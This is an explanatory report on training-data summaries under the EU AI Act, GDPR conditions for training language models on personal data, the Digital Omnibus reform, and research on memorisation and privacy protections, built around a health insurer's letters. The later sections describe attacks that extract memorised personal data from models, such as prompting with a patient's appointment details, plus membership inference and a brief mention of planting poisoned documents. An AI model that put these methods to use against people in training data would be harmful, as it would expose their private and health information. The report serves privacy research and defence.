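The number of summaries grew quickly once enforcement was near. In March, Tech Policy Press (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, still reported nothing from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The AI Office gained its power to fine on 2 August, and three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information, according to the lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The auditors had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December. The current results are on a website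 that Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin maintains, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. It has graded 64 of the 80:

| Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France | B+ to A+ | B+ to A+ |
| Nvidia | C+ to B | C+ |
| Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral | C | C |
| xAI | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
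| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The group also found no summary for 46 models that it thinks should have one, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its list is preliminary. Several models may share one summary, and outsiders often cannot tell whether two versions are the same model for legal purposes.

A low grade does not prove a breach either. The graders count the template's optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that volunteer more, so a provider that meets only the legal minimum loses marks. They also leave out fields that do not apply. Bria AI did well partly because it trains only on licensed images, about which the template requires very little information. The graders cannot see the training data, so they can judge whether a form is complete and plausible but cannot confirm that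 it is accurate.

### The usual gaps

Some of the large companies' summaries omit information central to the template's purpose. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, as of early August, most providers named Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages, but not the version they had used. Knowing the version would let a website's owner look up which of her pages it included. None of the providers had listed the websites they crawled themselves, although the template calls for such a list. Some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which a site's owner needs in order to block them.

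The wording is often vague too. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether the company used it for the model in question. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date. Google covered whole families of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that revealed differences within a family. xAI did not mention child sexual abuse material in the field for removing illegal content.

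The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its own on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. OpenAI believes it is complying, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

A broader measure of openness fell before most of these summaries appeared. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, releasing and monitoring their main models. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

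The drop is partly due to changes in how openness was measured. Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators, added some on how companies acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024 they relied on reports from the companies, but in 2025 several companies did not send one, so the team had to search for the information itself. Still, most companies that appeared in both years scored lower, from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, and some withdrew information they had once published. AI21 Labs, for instance, no longer reports the computation and energy it used for training. Openness probably did decline, though by less than 17 points.

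### Would complete disclosure be enough?

Shen and colleagues doubt that properly completing such forms would achieve what legislators want. They argue that disclosure policy falls short in its requirements, its enforcement and its effect on behaviour.

Their argument about what to ask for rests on a scale of access to the data:

- **Level 1a:** a description of the dataset, such as its sources, size and cleaning.
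- **Level 1b:** a description of the supply chain, such as who collected and labelled the data, and under what licence or consent.
- **Level 2a:** membership access, where someone submits a document and learns whether it was in the training data.
- **Level 2b:** access to part of the data, such as a sample.
- **Level 2c:** access to all of it.

Each purpose needs a minimum level of disclosure. A shopper avoiding models trained on personal data needs only level 1a, whereas an author checking whether a company used her book needs 2a. An auditor testing whether the data represents a population needs a large random sample (2b) or everything (2c). AB 2013 and the EU summary reach only level 1, even though supporters of both have invoked copyright and privacy to justify them. The EU's list of domains, if anyone published it, would come closest to membership access, but it would cover only whole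 websites, and only the larger ones.

Membership access would be difficult to build. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations, and a looser search will match texts that are merely similar. Testing the finished model is no substitute for searching the data, because a model may never reproduce a document it learned from. Liu and colleagues also found in an experiment that a model can complete a passage word for word without having been trained on it.

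Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. In 1994 the US food regulator sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later gave up random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than food, which a laboratory can buy and test. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Developers who disclose that they used copyrighted books also risk being sued. Anthropic's settlement cost about $3,000 per work, so a possible $2,500 penalty for poor disclosure looks small by comparison. The EU's fines are large enough to change developers' incentives, if the AI Office imposes them.

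Even accurate and well-enforced disclosures may have little effect. Few consumers would read them, and those who did might find no alternative, since most large models are trained on much the same web data. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose, for example by listing thousands of sources without indicating which ones mattered.

Events since August support part of this argument. The rise from four summaries to 80 suggests that a deadline backed by fines makes companies publish, though the auditors may also have become better at searching, and there are more new models to cover. The summaries are still mediocre. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and non-profits who can interpret them for the public. The Dublin group already does this, and its grades let companies buying a model compare suppliers quickly.

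### The case for publishing less

The companies' main objection is trade secrets. In its complaint against California's AB 2013, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would reveal its methods to competitors. Developers regard the choice, mix and treatment of data as core intellectual capital, according to an analysis by the law firm Goodwin cited by the news site PYMNTS. PYMNTS also notes that the law does not define how much detail is enough.

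Open Future replies that complete summaries would reveal nothing of competitive value, because the large developers all draw on nearly the same public web and their lists of domains would be almost identical. That is plausible for website names but less so for a company's filters or the proportions in which it mixes its sources. Under the EU template, however, providers do not have to disclose the proportions and only have to describe the filters in general terms. Trade secrecy therefore does not really explain why a provider would omit the version of Common Crawl it used.

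Security concerns might justify delaying the list of crawled sites, or withholding a few small sites that carry unusual weight in training, but they hardly justify publishing no names. Someone who knows which sites a company crawls has a better idea of where to plant poisoned documents, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggested that a few hundred may be enough. But an attacker can already guess most of the big sites, and a site's owner can see in its access logs which crawlers visit.

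A third defence is that the template is unclear. In January 2026 Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. The auditors have some sympathy, because they found it hard to decide what an ideal answer would be in some fields, partly because the Commission had settled the final version in private. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, ask the AI Office for a guide to each field, more questions with fixed answers and a central website for all the summaries. These changes would help, but small projects with far fewer lawyers have completed the existing form.

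### What a publisher or a patient could do with a summary

Suppose a small publisher of medical handbooks wants to know whether a large laboratory trained on its website. A typical summary would confirm that the laboratory used Common Crawl and its own crawlers, and that it claims to respect opt-outs. The summary would not give the Common Crawl version or the domains crawled, so the publisher could not check whether its pages were included. It would also leave out the crawler's name, which the publisher would need to block future visits. The publisher could write to the laboratory, which need not answer, or use the AI Office's complaint tool. A lawyer might use such summaries to decide which companies to question, but they would be weak evidence that any company had copied a particular handbook.

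A properly completed summary would help more, but mainly the owners of large websites. The handbooks' own site might fall below the top 10%, and copies on other sites would be listed under those sites' names. The template also covers only data used in training. Anthropic says none of its commercial models were trained on the pirated books, so the books would not have appeared even in complete summaries.

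A patient who once described her illness on a public forum would learn even less. The template has no field for stating directly whether crawled pages contain personal data, and if she saw the forum's name, she would know only that her post might be in the training data. The fields on user data are more useful. If a provider states that it trains on conversations with its chatbot, she can look for a way to opt out, which OpenAI offers, or keep her diagnosis out of the chat.

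If she is one of the insurer's customers, her letters won't appear in any public summary. The maker of the open-weight model has never seen them, and the AI Act doesn't require the insurer to publish what it used for fine-tuning. To find out whether the insurer trained on her letters, she has to ask under privacy law, and the insurer can answer reliably only if someone kept the log.

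## When may personal data be used to train a language model?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It covers any use of personal data, including training a model on it. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is secret, so it includes a name in a public forum post as well as one in a letter to an insurer. The GDPR allows training on both if the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, meets certain conditions.

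### The conditions

The controller needs a legal ground to train a model on personal data. The GDPR lists six, but only consent and legitimate interest are of much use to a company for this purpose. A contract with the customer is a third possibility, but it covers only the processing that the contract requires, and an insurer, for example, can settle a claim without training a model.

The controller must also state its purpose when it collects the data. It may reuse the data only for a compatible purpose, unless it has consent or a law allows other uses. The insurer's customers sent their letters to settle claims. Whether training is compatible with this depends on how closely the two purposes are related, how sensitive the data is, how training could affect the customers and what safeguards the insurer has in place. Training a model to draft replies to the letters is fairly close to the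 original purpose, but training one to help staff set premiums is much further from it.

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose needs. Notice means telling people what the controller is doing with their data, on what legal ground, and what rights they have. A controller that got the data from a source other than the people themselves, such as the web, may skip individual notices if giving them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but regulators read this exception narrowly.

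A person can object to a use based on legitimate interest by giving reasons that relate to her own situation. The controller must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for a legal claim. She can demand erasure if her objection succeeds, if the use was unlawful or if the controller no longer needs the data. The controller normally has a month to answer. The insurer can remove her letters before training, but after training the model's weights may still retain some of their content.

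### The legitimate-interest test

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained how legitimate interest applies to AI. The Irish authority, which had intervened over AI training at Meta and X, had asked for guidance because the national authorities had no common position. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the controller has to work through three steps and document its reasoning:

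1. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative. Building a chat assistant or a fraud detector can qualify, but "developing AI" would probably be too vague.
2. Training on the data must be necessary. If a model trained without personal data would do the job, the controller fails this step.
3. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the controller's. This depends on how private the data is, what harm could follow, and whether people could reasonably expect the use.

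If the controller fails the third step, it can add safeguards and try again. It could let people opt out without giving a reason, or wait some months between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to object. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as additional safeguards. A line in a privacy policy doesn't prove that customers expected their data to be used to train a model.

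### Text scraped from the web

A laboratory that scrapes billions of pages for a general-purpose model can pass the first step by describing the type of model, its expected functions and whether it will be sold.

Necessity is harder to show. Names appear all over the web and no filter catches every one, but the laboratory can exclude sites that contain little else, such as directories of people. An authority might also ask why openly licensed text is not enough, and the laboratory would answer that there is too little of it to train a leading model.

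At the third step, it counts against the laboratory that most people on those pages have never dealt with it. A woman who described her divorce on a forum in 2009 could not have expected a language model to learn from her post, and she may not know that it is still online. The EDPB also counts the scale and indiscriminate nature of scraping against the developer, and warns that people who feel watched may censor themselves. In the laboratory's favour, it has no interest in her as an individual, and her post hardly influences the model. The safeguards may therefore decide the outcome. The laboratory could skip websites on sensitive subjects, respect robots.txt and keep an opt-out list that people can join before the crawl. With all of these, it has a reasonable case for using ordinary personal data, though the national authority makes the final judgement.

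Scraped text also contains special-category data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. Article 9 of the GDPR bans using such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. One exception covers data that a person has clearly made public herself. It may cover her own post about her depression, but it doesn't cover her neighbour's post about it.

The EU's Court of Justice made the ban stricter in 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. It held that if a company collects mixed data as a block and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Read literally, this would make almost every large crawl unlawful. Models trained on such crawls are still sold throughout the EU, so developers are working under a rule they probably cannot fully meet.

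### The insurer's letters

Leaving health data aside for now, the insurer has a real and specific interest in answering letters faster. Summarising applications for pricing staff is a separate purpose and needs its own assessment. To show necessity, the insurer would have to explain why it needs names at all, and why it needs two million letters instead of 200,000. It can test whether it needs the larger number by fine-tuning on each amount and comparing the drafts.

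The insurer also has its customers' addresses, so it can tell them about the plan, give them three months to opt out and remove the letters of those who do. But many customers had to write to get a claim paid, and they may fear that their words will affect their premiums. The insurer would probably pass the test for drafting replies, but its case for the pricing summaries is much weaker.

But these are letters to a health insurer, and nearly all reveal something about someone's health. The insurer therefore needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal ground. The exception for legal claims allows its staff to read a letter when they settle a dispute, but applying it to training would be hard to justify. The AI Act's new exception for correcting bias covers only that purpose. This leaves two realistic options.

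One option is to remove everything that could identify the writer, so that the letters are no longer personal data. The insurer's program masks names, addresses and diagnoses, but the remaining text can still reveal them. "My insulin pump" reveals a masked diagnosis, and a liver transplant in a village of 300 people reveals a masked name. If the program works on 99.5% of the letters, 10,000 still identify someone. The insurer also has to keep the originals for its claims files. An authority may therefore treat the masked letters as merely pseudonymised, which means that someone could still link them to the customers. Pseudonymised health data remains subject to the ban.

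The other option is explicit consent. Refusing must not affect a customer's claim or premium, and she must be able to withdraw consent later. If customers agreed to the use of one letter in five, the insurer would have 400,000 letters, which may be plenty for fine-tuning. These letters would not be a random sample, so the insurer would need to check which groups and kinds of letter were missing. Consent still looks like the safer choice, preferably with the masking as well.

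### When a model counts as anonymous

If a trained model's weights contain no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, and nobody can demand erasure from it. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data. The European Data Protection Board rejected that claim as a general rule, because training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights and people can sometimes extract it.

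A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant probability that someone extracts their data directly from the weights and an insignificant probability that their data appears in a reply, whether or not the user was looking for it. The assessment covers all the means of obtaining the data that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, technology and any other information they have. Models designed to reproduce personal data, such as one that copies someone's voice, cannot qualify.

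How much testing an authority demands depends on who has access to the model. Anyone can download the open-weight model, remove its output filters and attack it by any method. Only employees can use the insurer's version, so the authority may accept fewer tests. But those employees can look up the original letters, and might recognise a customer from an output that a stranger could not link to anyone.

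The controller bears the burden of proof. Useful evidence includes which sources it left out, how it filtered the data, how it trained the model and how the model performed under simulated attacks. One training method, differential privacy, limits how much a model can learn from any one person. Resistance to one attack is only weak evidence that the model will resist others. If the documentation does not convince the authority, the authority can find the controller in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

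This test is hard to meet because a single memorised letter out of two million could defeat the claim. The insurer would be wise to assume that its model is not anonymous, restrict access to it and plan for erasure requests.

### If the maker trained unlawfully

If the maker of the open-weight model had no valid legal ground for its training data, an authority can fine the maker or order it to delete the unlawful part of the data. If deleting only that part is impossible, the authority can order deletion of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It can also count the original breach against the maker when it judges the maker's later use of the model.

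If the model is anonymous, the maker's breach doesn't make it unlawful for the insurer to run it, though the insurer still needs a legal ground for the customer data it puts in. The maker's claim that the model is anonymous is not enough to establish that it is.

If the model contains personal data, the insurer is responsible for its own use of that data. The EDPB expects a deployer to have made an appropriate check that the maker trained the model lawfully. The deployer should look at the source of the data, including whether it was a data breach, and at whether an authority or court has ruled against the maker. The check should be more thorough where the risk to the people in the training data is greater. A deployer that ignores a ruling against the maker will find it hard to show that its check was appropriate. If the provider of a high-risk system declares under the AI Act that it complies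 with privacy law, authorities may take the declaration into account, but it does not prove compliance.

Such a check is difficult because many public training summaries are vague, as the Dublin group found. The insurer can read the summary, search for rulings, ask the maker questions and keep the answers on file. These steps may not uncover a breach, but they would show an authority that the insurer had looked for one.

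### The Digital Omnibus

In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI training to the GDPR. A new Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to dig.watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, controllers would still have to show necessity, pass the balancing test and offer an unconditional right to object. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a separate exception to Article 9 for special-category data that ends up in training sets.

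The first draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, kept the AI clause, but the second, dated 15 April 2026, rejected it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the clause was still missing in June and that much of the wider reform had moved into explanatory passages and future guidance. That month the governments' ambassadors dropped the draft from their agenda for lack of support, according to Tar's *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (2026). Ireland then took over the negotiations and restored the clause as Article 88 bis.

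The Council adopted this version on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package. Cornelißen (2026) gives the fullest account of its safeguards in *Daten-Omnibus*.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council drafts, April to June 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names legitimate interest as a ground for AI | Yes | No | Yes |
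| Right to object | Unconditional | Existing right | Existing right, for AI uses on any legal ground |
| Special-category data in training | Allowed where removal is not feasible | Exception does not cover data from users' prompts | Incidental remnants only |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymised data |

Under the October text, a company may not deliberately collect health data for training. It must delete any it finds or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This might excuse the insurer for the few health details that a good masking program missed, but hardly for leaving two million letters unmasked.

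The text also provides that pseudonymised data is not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. This would not help the insurer, because it can identify them. It also would not help a contractor that fine-tunes the model for the insurer, because firms that process data on someone else's behalf remain under the GDPR.

Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the three institutions then have to agree on a common text. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) found the camps still far apart. The existing GDPR applies until a new law takes effect.

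### For and against the change

The best argument for the change is legal certainty. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, as Cornelißen notes, but lawyers dispute whether they may. The EDPB's 35-page explanation of the test leaves nearly every point to case-by-case judgement. National laws also differ. In Italy, for instance, nobody may use data processed in breach of privacy law. This uncertainty is probably harder on small companies than on those with large legal teams.

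Developers cannot rely on consent to use personal data in web text, because they have no way to contact most of the people mentioned on billions of pages, and tracking them down would mean collecting more data about them. Nor can they remove every stray mention of an illness from trillions of words. A workable rule for handling the mentions that remain may protect people better than a ban that every large developer breaks.

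The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that it would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", including decades-old chats and data about people who were never the company's customers. The group thinks the safeguards only repeat existing duties, and it expects the largest American companies to gain most because they hold the most data.

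noyb and Cornelißen disagree about what the text would do. Cornelißen holds that the balancing test survives because it is part of the legal ground the new article refers to. That seems the more natural reading. noyb also overstates its point about the safeguards. People can currently object only to uses based on legitimate interest or a public task, so extending that right to every AI use would add protection. But noyb's worry would remain even if the test survived, because a company could cite the new article as a sign that lawmakers had already weighed the interests. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, warns of such a presumption in favour of large-scale reuse.

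This is also a problem for the argument that the clause gives companies certainty. They gain little certainty if authorities still have to balance the interests in every case, but if the clause settles most cases in advance, people lose much of the protection that the balancing gave them.

In February 2026, the data protection authorities saw no need for the clause, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, but if lawmakers kept it, they wanted clarity on the balancing assessment and the right to object, as well as more transparency. The October text seems to meet these requests only in part. It confirms the right to object, but people would still have to give reasons, which the Commission's version would not have required. An unconditional opt-out would be a better compromise, since developers would get their legal ground and people could refuse without giving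 reasons.

### The United States and Singapore

The United States regulates privacy mainly by sector and by state, so a company there generally needs no legal ground to train on personal data, as long as it breaks no particular rule. California lets people ask a business to delete data it collected from them, but its privacy law excludes most information that is lawfully public, which covers much of what crawlers collect. An American health insurer would look first to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which allows insurers to use patients' data for their own "health care operations" without asking. Drafting replies to customers may well qualify. HIPAA also has a much easier test than the EU's for when data is no longer covered. The insurer must remove 18 listed kinds of identifier and must not know that the rest could identify someone.

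Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act generally requires consent but makes wide exceptions. A company may use publicly available data without consent. It may also use data it already holds to improve its services or develop new ones, if it cannot reasonably do so with anonymous data and a reasonable person would find the use appropriate. In 2024 the country's regulator confirmed that this exception can cover developing AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. The Act has no separate ban on using health data and no general right to erasure, though companies must stop keeping personal data they no longer need. In Singapore, the insurer could probably train on its letters without asking anyone, as long as it could explain why masked letters would not work.

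## Can personal data be kept out of a model, or taken out afterwards?

A model memorises a text when it stores it accurately enough for someone to extract it. General patterns, such as grammar or the usual layout of a complaint, help the model predict the text of millions of letters. A policy number follows no pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing it.

A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data, because each copy pushes the weights towards the same string. Larger models also memorise more. Carlini and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), measured both effects. Each tenfold increase in model size, number of copies or length of the passage used as a prompt added roughly the same amount to the text they could extract.

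Fine-tuning on a small private collection combines several of these risks. The insurer's letters are full of names, dates and reference numbers, and one customer may write ten times about the same illness. Fine-tuning also often repeats the whole set.

### What researchers have extracted

According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first showed in 2021 that a large language model can reproduce its training text word for word. They recovered hundreds of passages, including names and phone numbers, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from an early version of ChatGPT, despite its safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models on eleven copyrighted books. They recovered nearly all of two books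 from one model, but most experiments yielded 10% of a book or less.

Most people's private details, unlike famous books, do not exist in many copies on the web, and whether models memorise them is more disputed. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, asked Meta's Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures. The model gave a precise birthday every time, and a consistent email address and home address in more than half of cases. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however, and celebrities' birthdays are widely available on the web.

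*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent leaks are guesses. Given a name and an employer, a model can construct a likely email address. In tests covering 32 languages, models "recovered" phone numbers mainly when the prompt already contained a nearly identical one, such as a fax number. Without such clues, recovery fell almost to zero. But the models tested were fairly old, and the largest had 13 billion weights.

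*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports leaks in much larger models, even with most guessing ruled out. The researchers used email addresses from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails a US regulator published, and discarded every address that could be guessed from the person's name by an obvious rule. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, produced 15.5% of the 200 remaining addresses and none of the invented addresses added as a control.

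They then trained the model further on harmless factual questions that contained no email addresses. Its recall of the Enron addresses rose to 37%, while its refusal rate stayed the same. Personal data can therefore remain in the weights unnoticed until later training makes it easier to reach. This result comes from one heavily copied dataset and one kind of training, but the insurer should test for leaks after its own fine-tuning even if the original model passed.

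Deliberate tests also find more copied training text than ordinary users would. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared deliberate and ordinary prompting on three models whose training data is public. With everyday sentences as prompts, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. With the opening of a training document as the prompt, the figure was 0.14% to 0.52%. Without a prompt, the models often copied as much as in the deliberate test, but mostly licences, computer code and templates.

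### The closest case to the insurer's

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, further trained a model with 9 billion weights on 378,035 medical notes from 26,948 American patients. The notes came to about a billion tokens, the same as the insurer's letters. They then measured how much the model revealed about a patient, depending on what someone already knew about that patient.

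Someone who knew only public facts about a patient, such as name, age and occupation, learned almost nothing from the model's outputs, which identified sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. But when someone had the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, doctor, practice and date of visit), 95.9% of outputs repeated some of the patient's notes word for word. The outputs also helped distinguish patients who had a diagnosis from those who did not, with an AUC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

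The test leaned towards the worst case, since the notes still contained names and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis. About 36% of the matching text was standard wording, such as "negative for chest pain". Even so, a clerk or a customer's former husband could plausibly exploit such a model at an insurer, because either may well know the customer's date of birth and her doctor.

In an earlier Yale study, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 hospital records to suggest diagnoses. The models became more accurate at diagnosis but also reproduced 3,192 items of legally protected patient information.

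### Was this letter in the training set?

Extraction recovers the text itself, while membership inference only establishes whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership reveals little if everyone knows that the insurer trained on its customers' letters, but it would reveal a great deal if the insurer had trained a model only on letters from people with HIV.

Most tests of whether a record was in the training data measure how confidently the model predicts it. High confidence may mean that the model was trained on the record, but it may also mean that the record is full of stock phrases. A tester therefore needs comparable records that were certainly not in the training set, and these are hard to find for web data. If all the comparison documents are newer, for example, dates alone can distinguish them from the training documents. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in a 2025 paper,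 listed in *Leak It* (2026), that simple methods could exploit such differences to beat published membership tests without using the model at all.

A weak test can also create false confidence. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran two tests on the same privately fine-tuned models. The weaker test had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.55, which looks like near-perfect privacy, but the stronger one had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.78. Luo and colleagues got near-chance results from eight methods, and it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the models and how much to the methods. Outsiders can hardly run the stronger tests on closed commercial models, because the providers do not disclose detailed probabilities or training data.

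The insurer is in a better position because it has both the model and the letters. It can set aside 10,000 letters at random before fine-tuning, then check whether a test can distinguish them from the letters it trained on.

### Removing identifiers and duplicates

Masking names and numbers before training takes little effort, and it would probably have weakened the attack on the medical model, which depended on the identifying details at the top of each note. But the remaining text can still reveal sensitive information. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs from the Yale models and found that 98 contained potentially sensitive details outside the standard list of identifiers, such as family relationships and treatments. Luo and colleagues cite research by Lukas and colleagues in which some leakage persisted after scrubbing. Heavier masking removes more of these details, but it also makes the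 model worse at tasks that depend on them, such as summarising a diagnosis.

Removing duplicates from the training data also helps. Lee and colleagues, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often, with no loss in accuracy. Deduplication takes little computation compared with training.

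Comparing whole letters would miss much of the repetition in the insurer's archive, though, because customers quote earlier correspondence at the bottom of new messages. Doctors similarly copy old notes into new ones, a habit that Ronaghi and colleagues single out as a risk. The insurer should look for repeated passages within each customer's file. This would still miss facts repeated in different words, such as an illness that a customer describes afresh in ten letters.

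### Differential privacy

Masking and deduplication lower the risk by an unpredictable amount, while differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on it. At each training step, the software calculates how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed cap. It then sums the changes and adds random noise, as *LLM-CEG* (2026) explains. The cap prevents any single record from moving the weights far, and the noise hides most of its remaining effect.

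The definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Let M be the training procedure, including its noise, and let S be any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail.

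Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the insurer used a certain letter, which is odds of 1 to 99. If ε is 2 and we ignore δ, examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.39. The new odds are at most 7.39 to 99, or a chance of about 7%.

The limit loosens quickly as ε grows. The last column below gives the average scores from the stronger membership test that Marek and colleagues ran on a model with a billion weights.

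| ε | Highest level that a 1% suspicion can reach | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| 2 | 7% | Not reported |
| 8 | 97% | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| No protection | 100% | 0.98 to 1.00 |

At ε = 8 the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, yet the test was noticeably less successful on the protected models than on the unprotected ones. The noise helped in practice, but the mathematics does not rule out a more successful test. Marek and colleagues also found more leakage when the private data resembled the model's pretraining data. An organisation that quotes ε = 8 should therefore publish its test results as well.

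The guarantee covers one unit, and someone has to choose that unit. If it is a letter, a customer who wrote several gets less protection, because the limits add up. With ε = 2 per letter, three letters have a combined ε of 6, which can raise the observer's suspicion that the insurer used them from 1% to 80%. Five letters can raise it above 99%. These are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower.

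The insurer could protect each customer rather than each letter by capping the combined influence of all her letters, which requires more noise or less data per person. Using only one letter from each customer would have the same effect. Neither method fully protects what a customer's husband wrote about her illness in his own letters.

### What the protection costs

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, and described it as the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, counting repeated sequences separately. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can still learn one that appears in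 many. They add that protecting each user, rather than each sequence, would suit data clearly linked to individual people.

Google tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model in the comparison showed some. The price was a large loss in quality:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
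|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna put the gap at roughly five years of progress. No larger successor seems to have followed. In June 2026, Google instead presented software for private fine-tuning in a talk titled *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026).

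Private fine-tuning is the realistic option for the insurer. It protects the letters but not personal data that the original model memorised. It is also slow. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), private training of a model with 3 billion weights took six times as long as ordinary training. At ε = 16, which is not a strict privacy setting, the privately trained model picked the reply people preferred in 55% of cases, compared with 64% without protection and 50% for guessing.

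Differentially private training also makes models less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and measured the share of its statements that the articles supported. For articles on recent AI products, the share was 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8, slightly below the 32.9% before any fine-tuning. The private models made things up rather than simply leaving out what they had failed to learn.

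The insurer could probably still teach a model its tone and the layout of its replies this way, since these recur in every letter. It should not expect the model to learn a rule about a rare drug that appears in only three letters, so such rules belong in documents that the model looks up.

### Output filters

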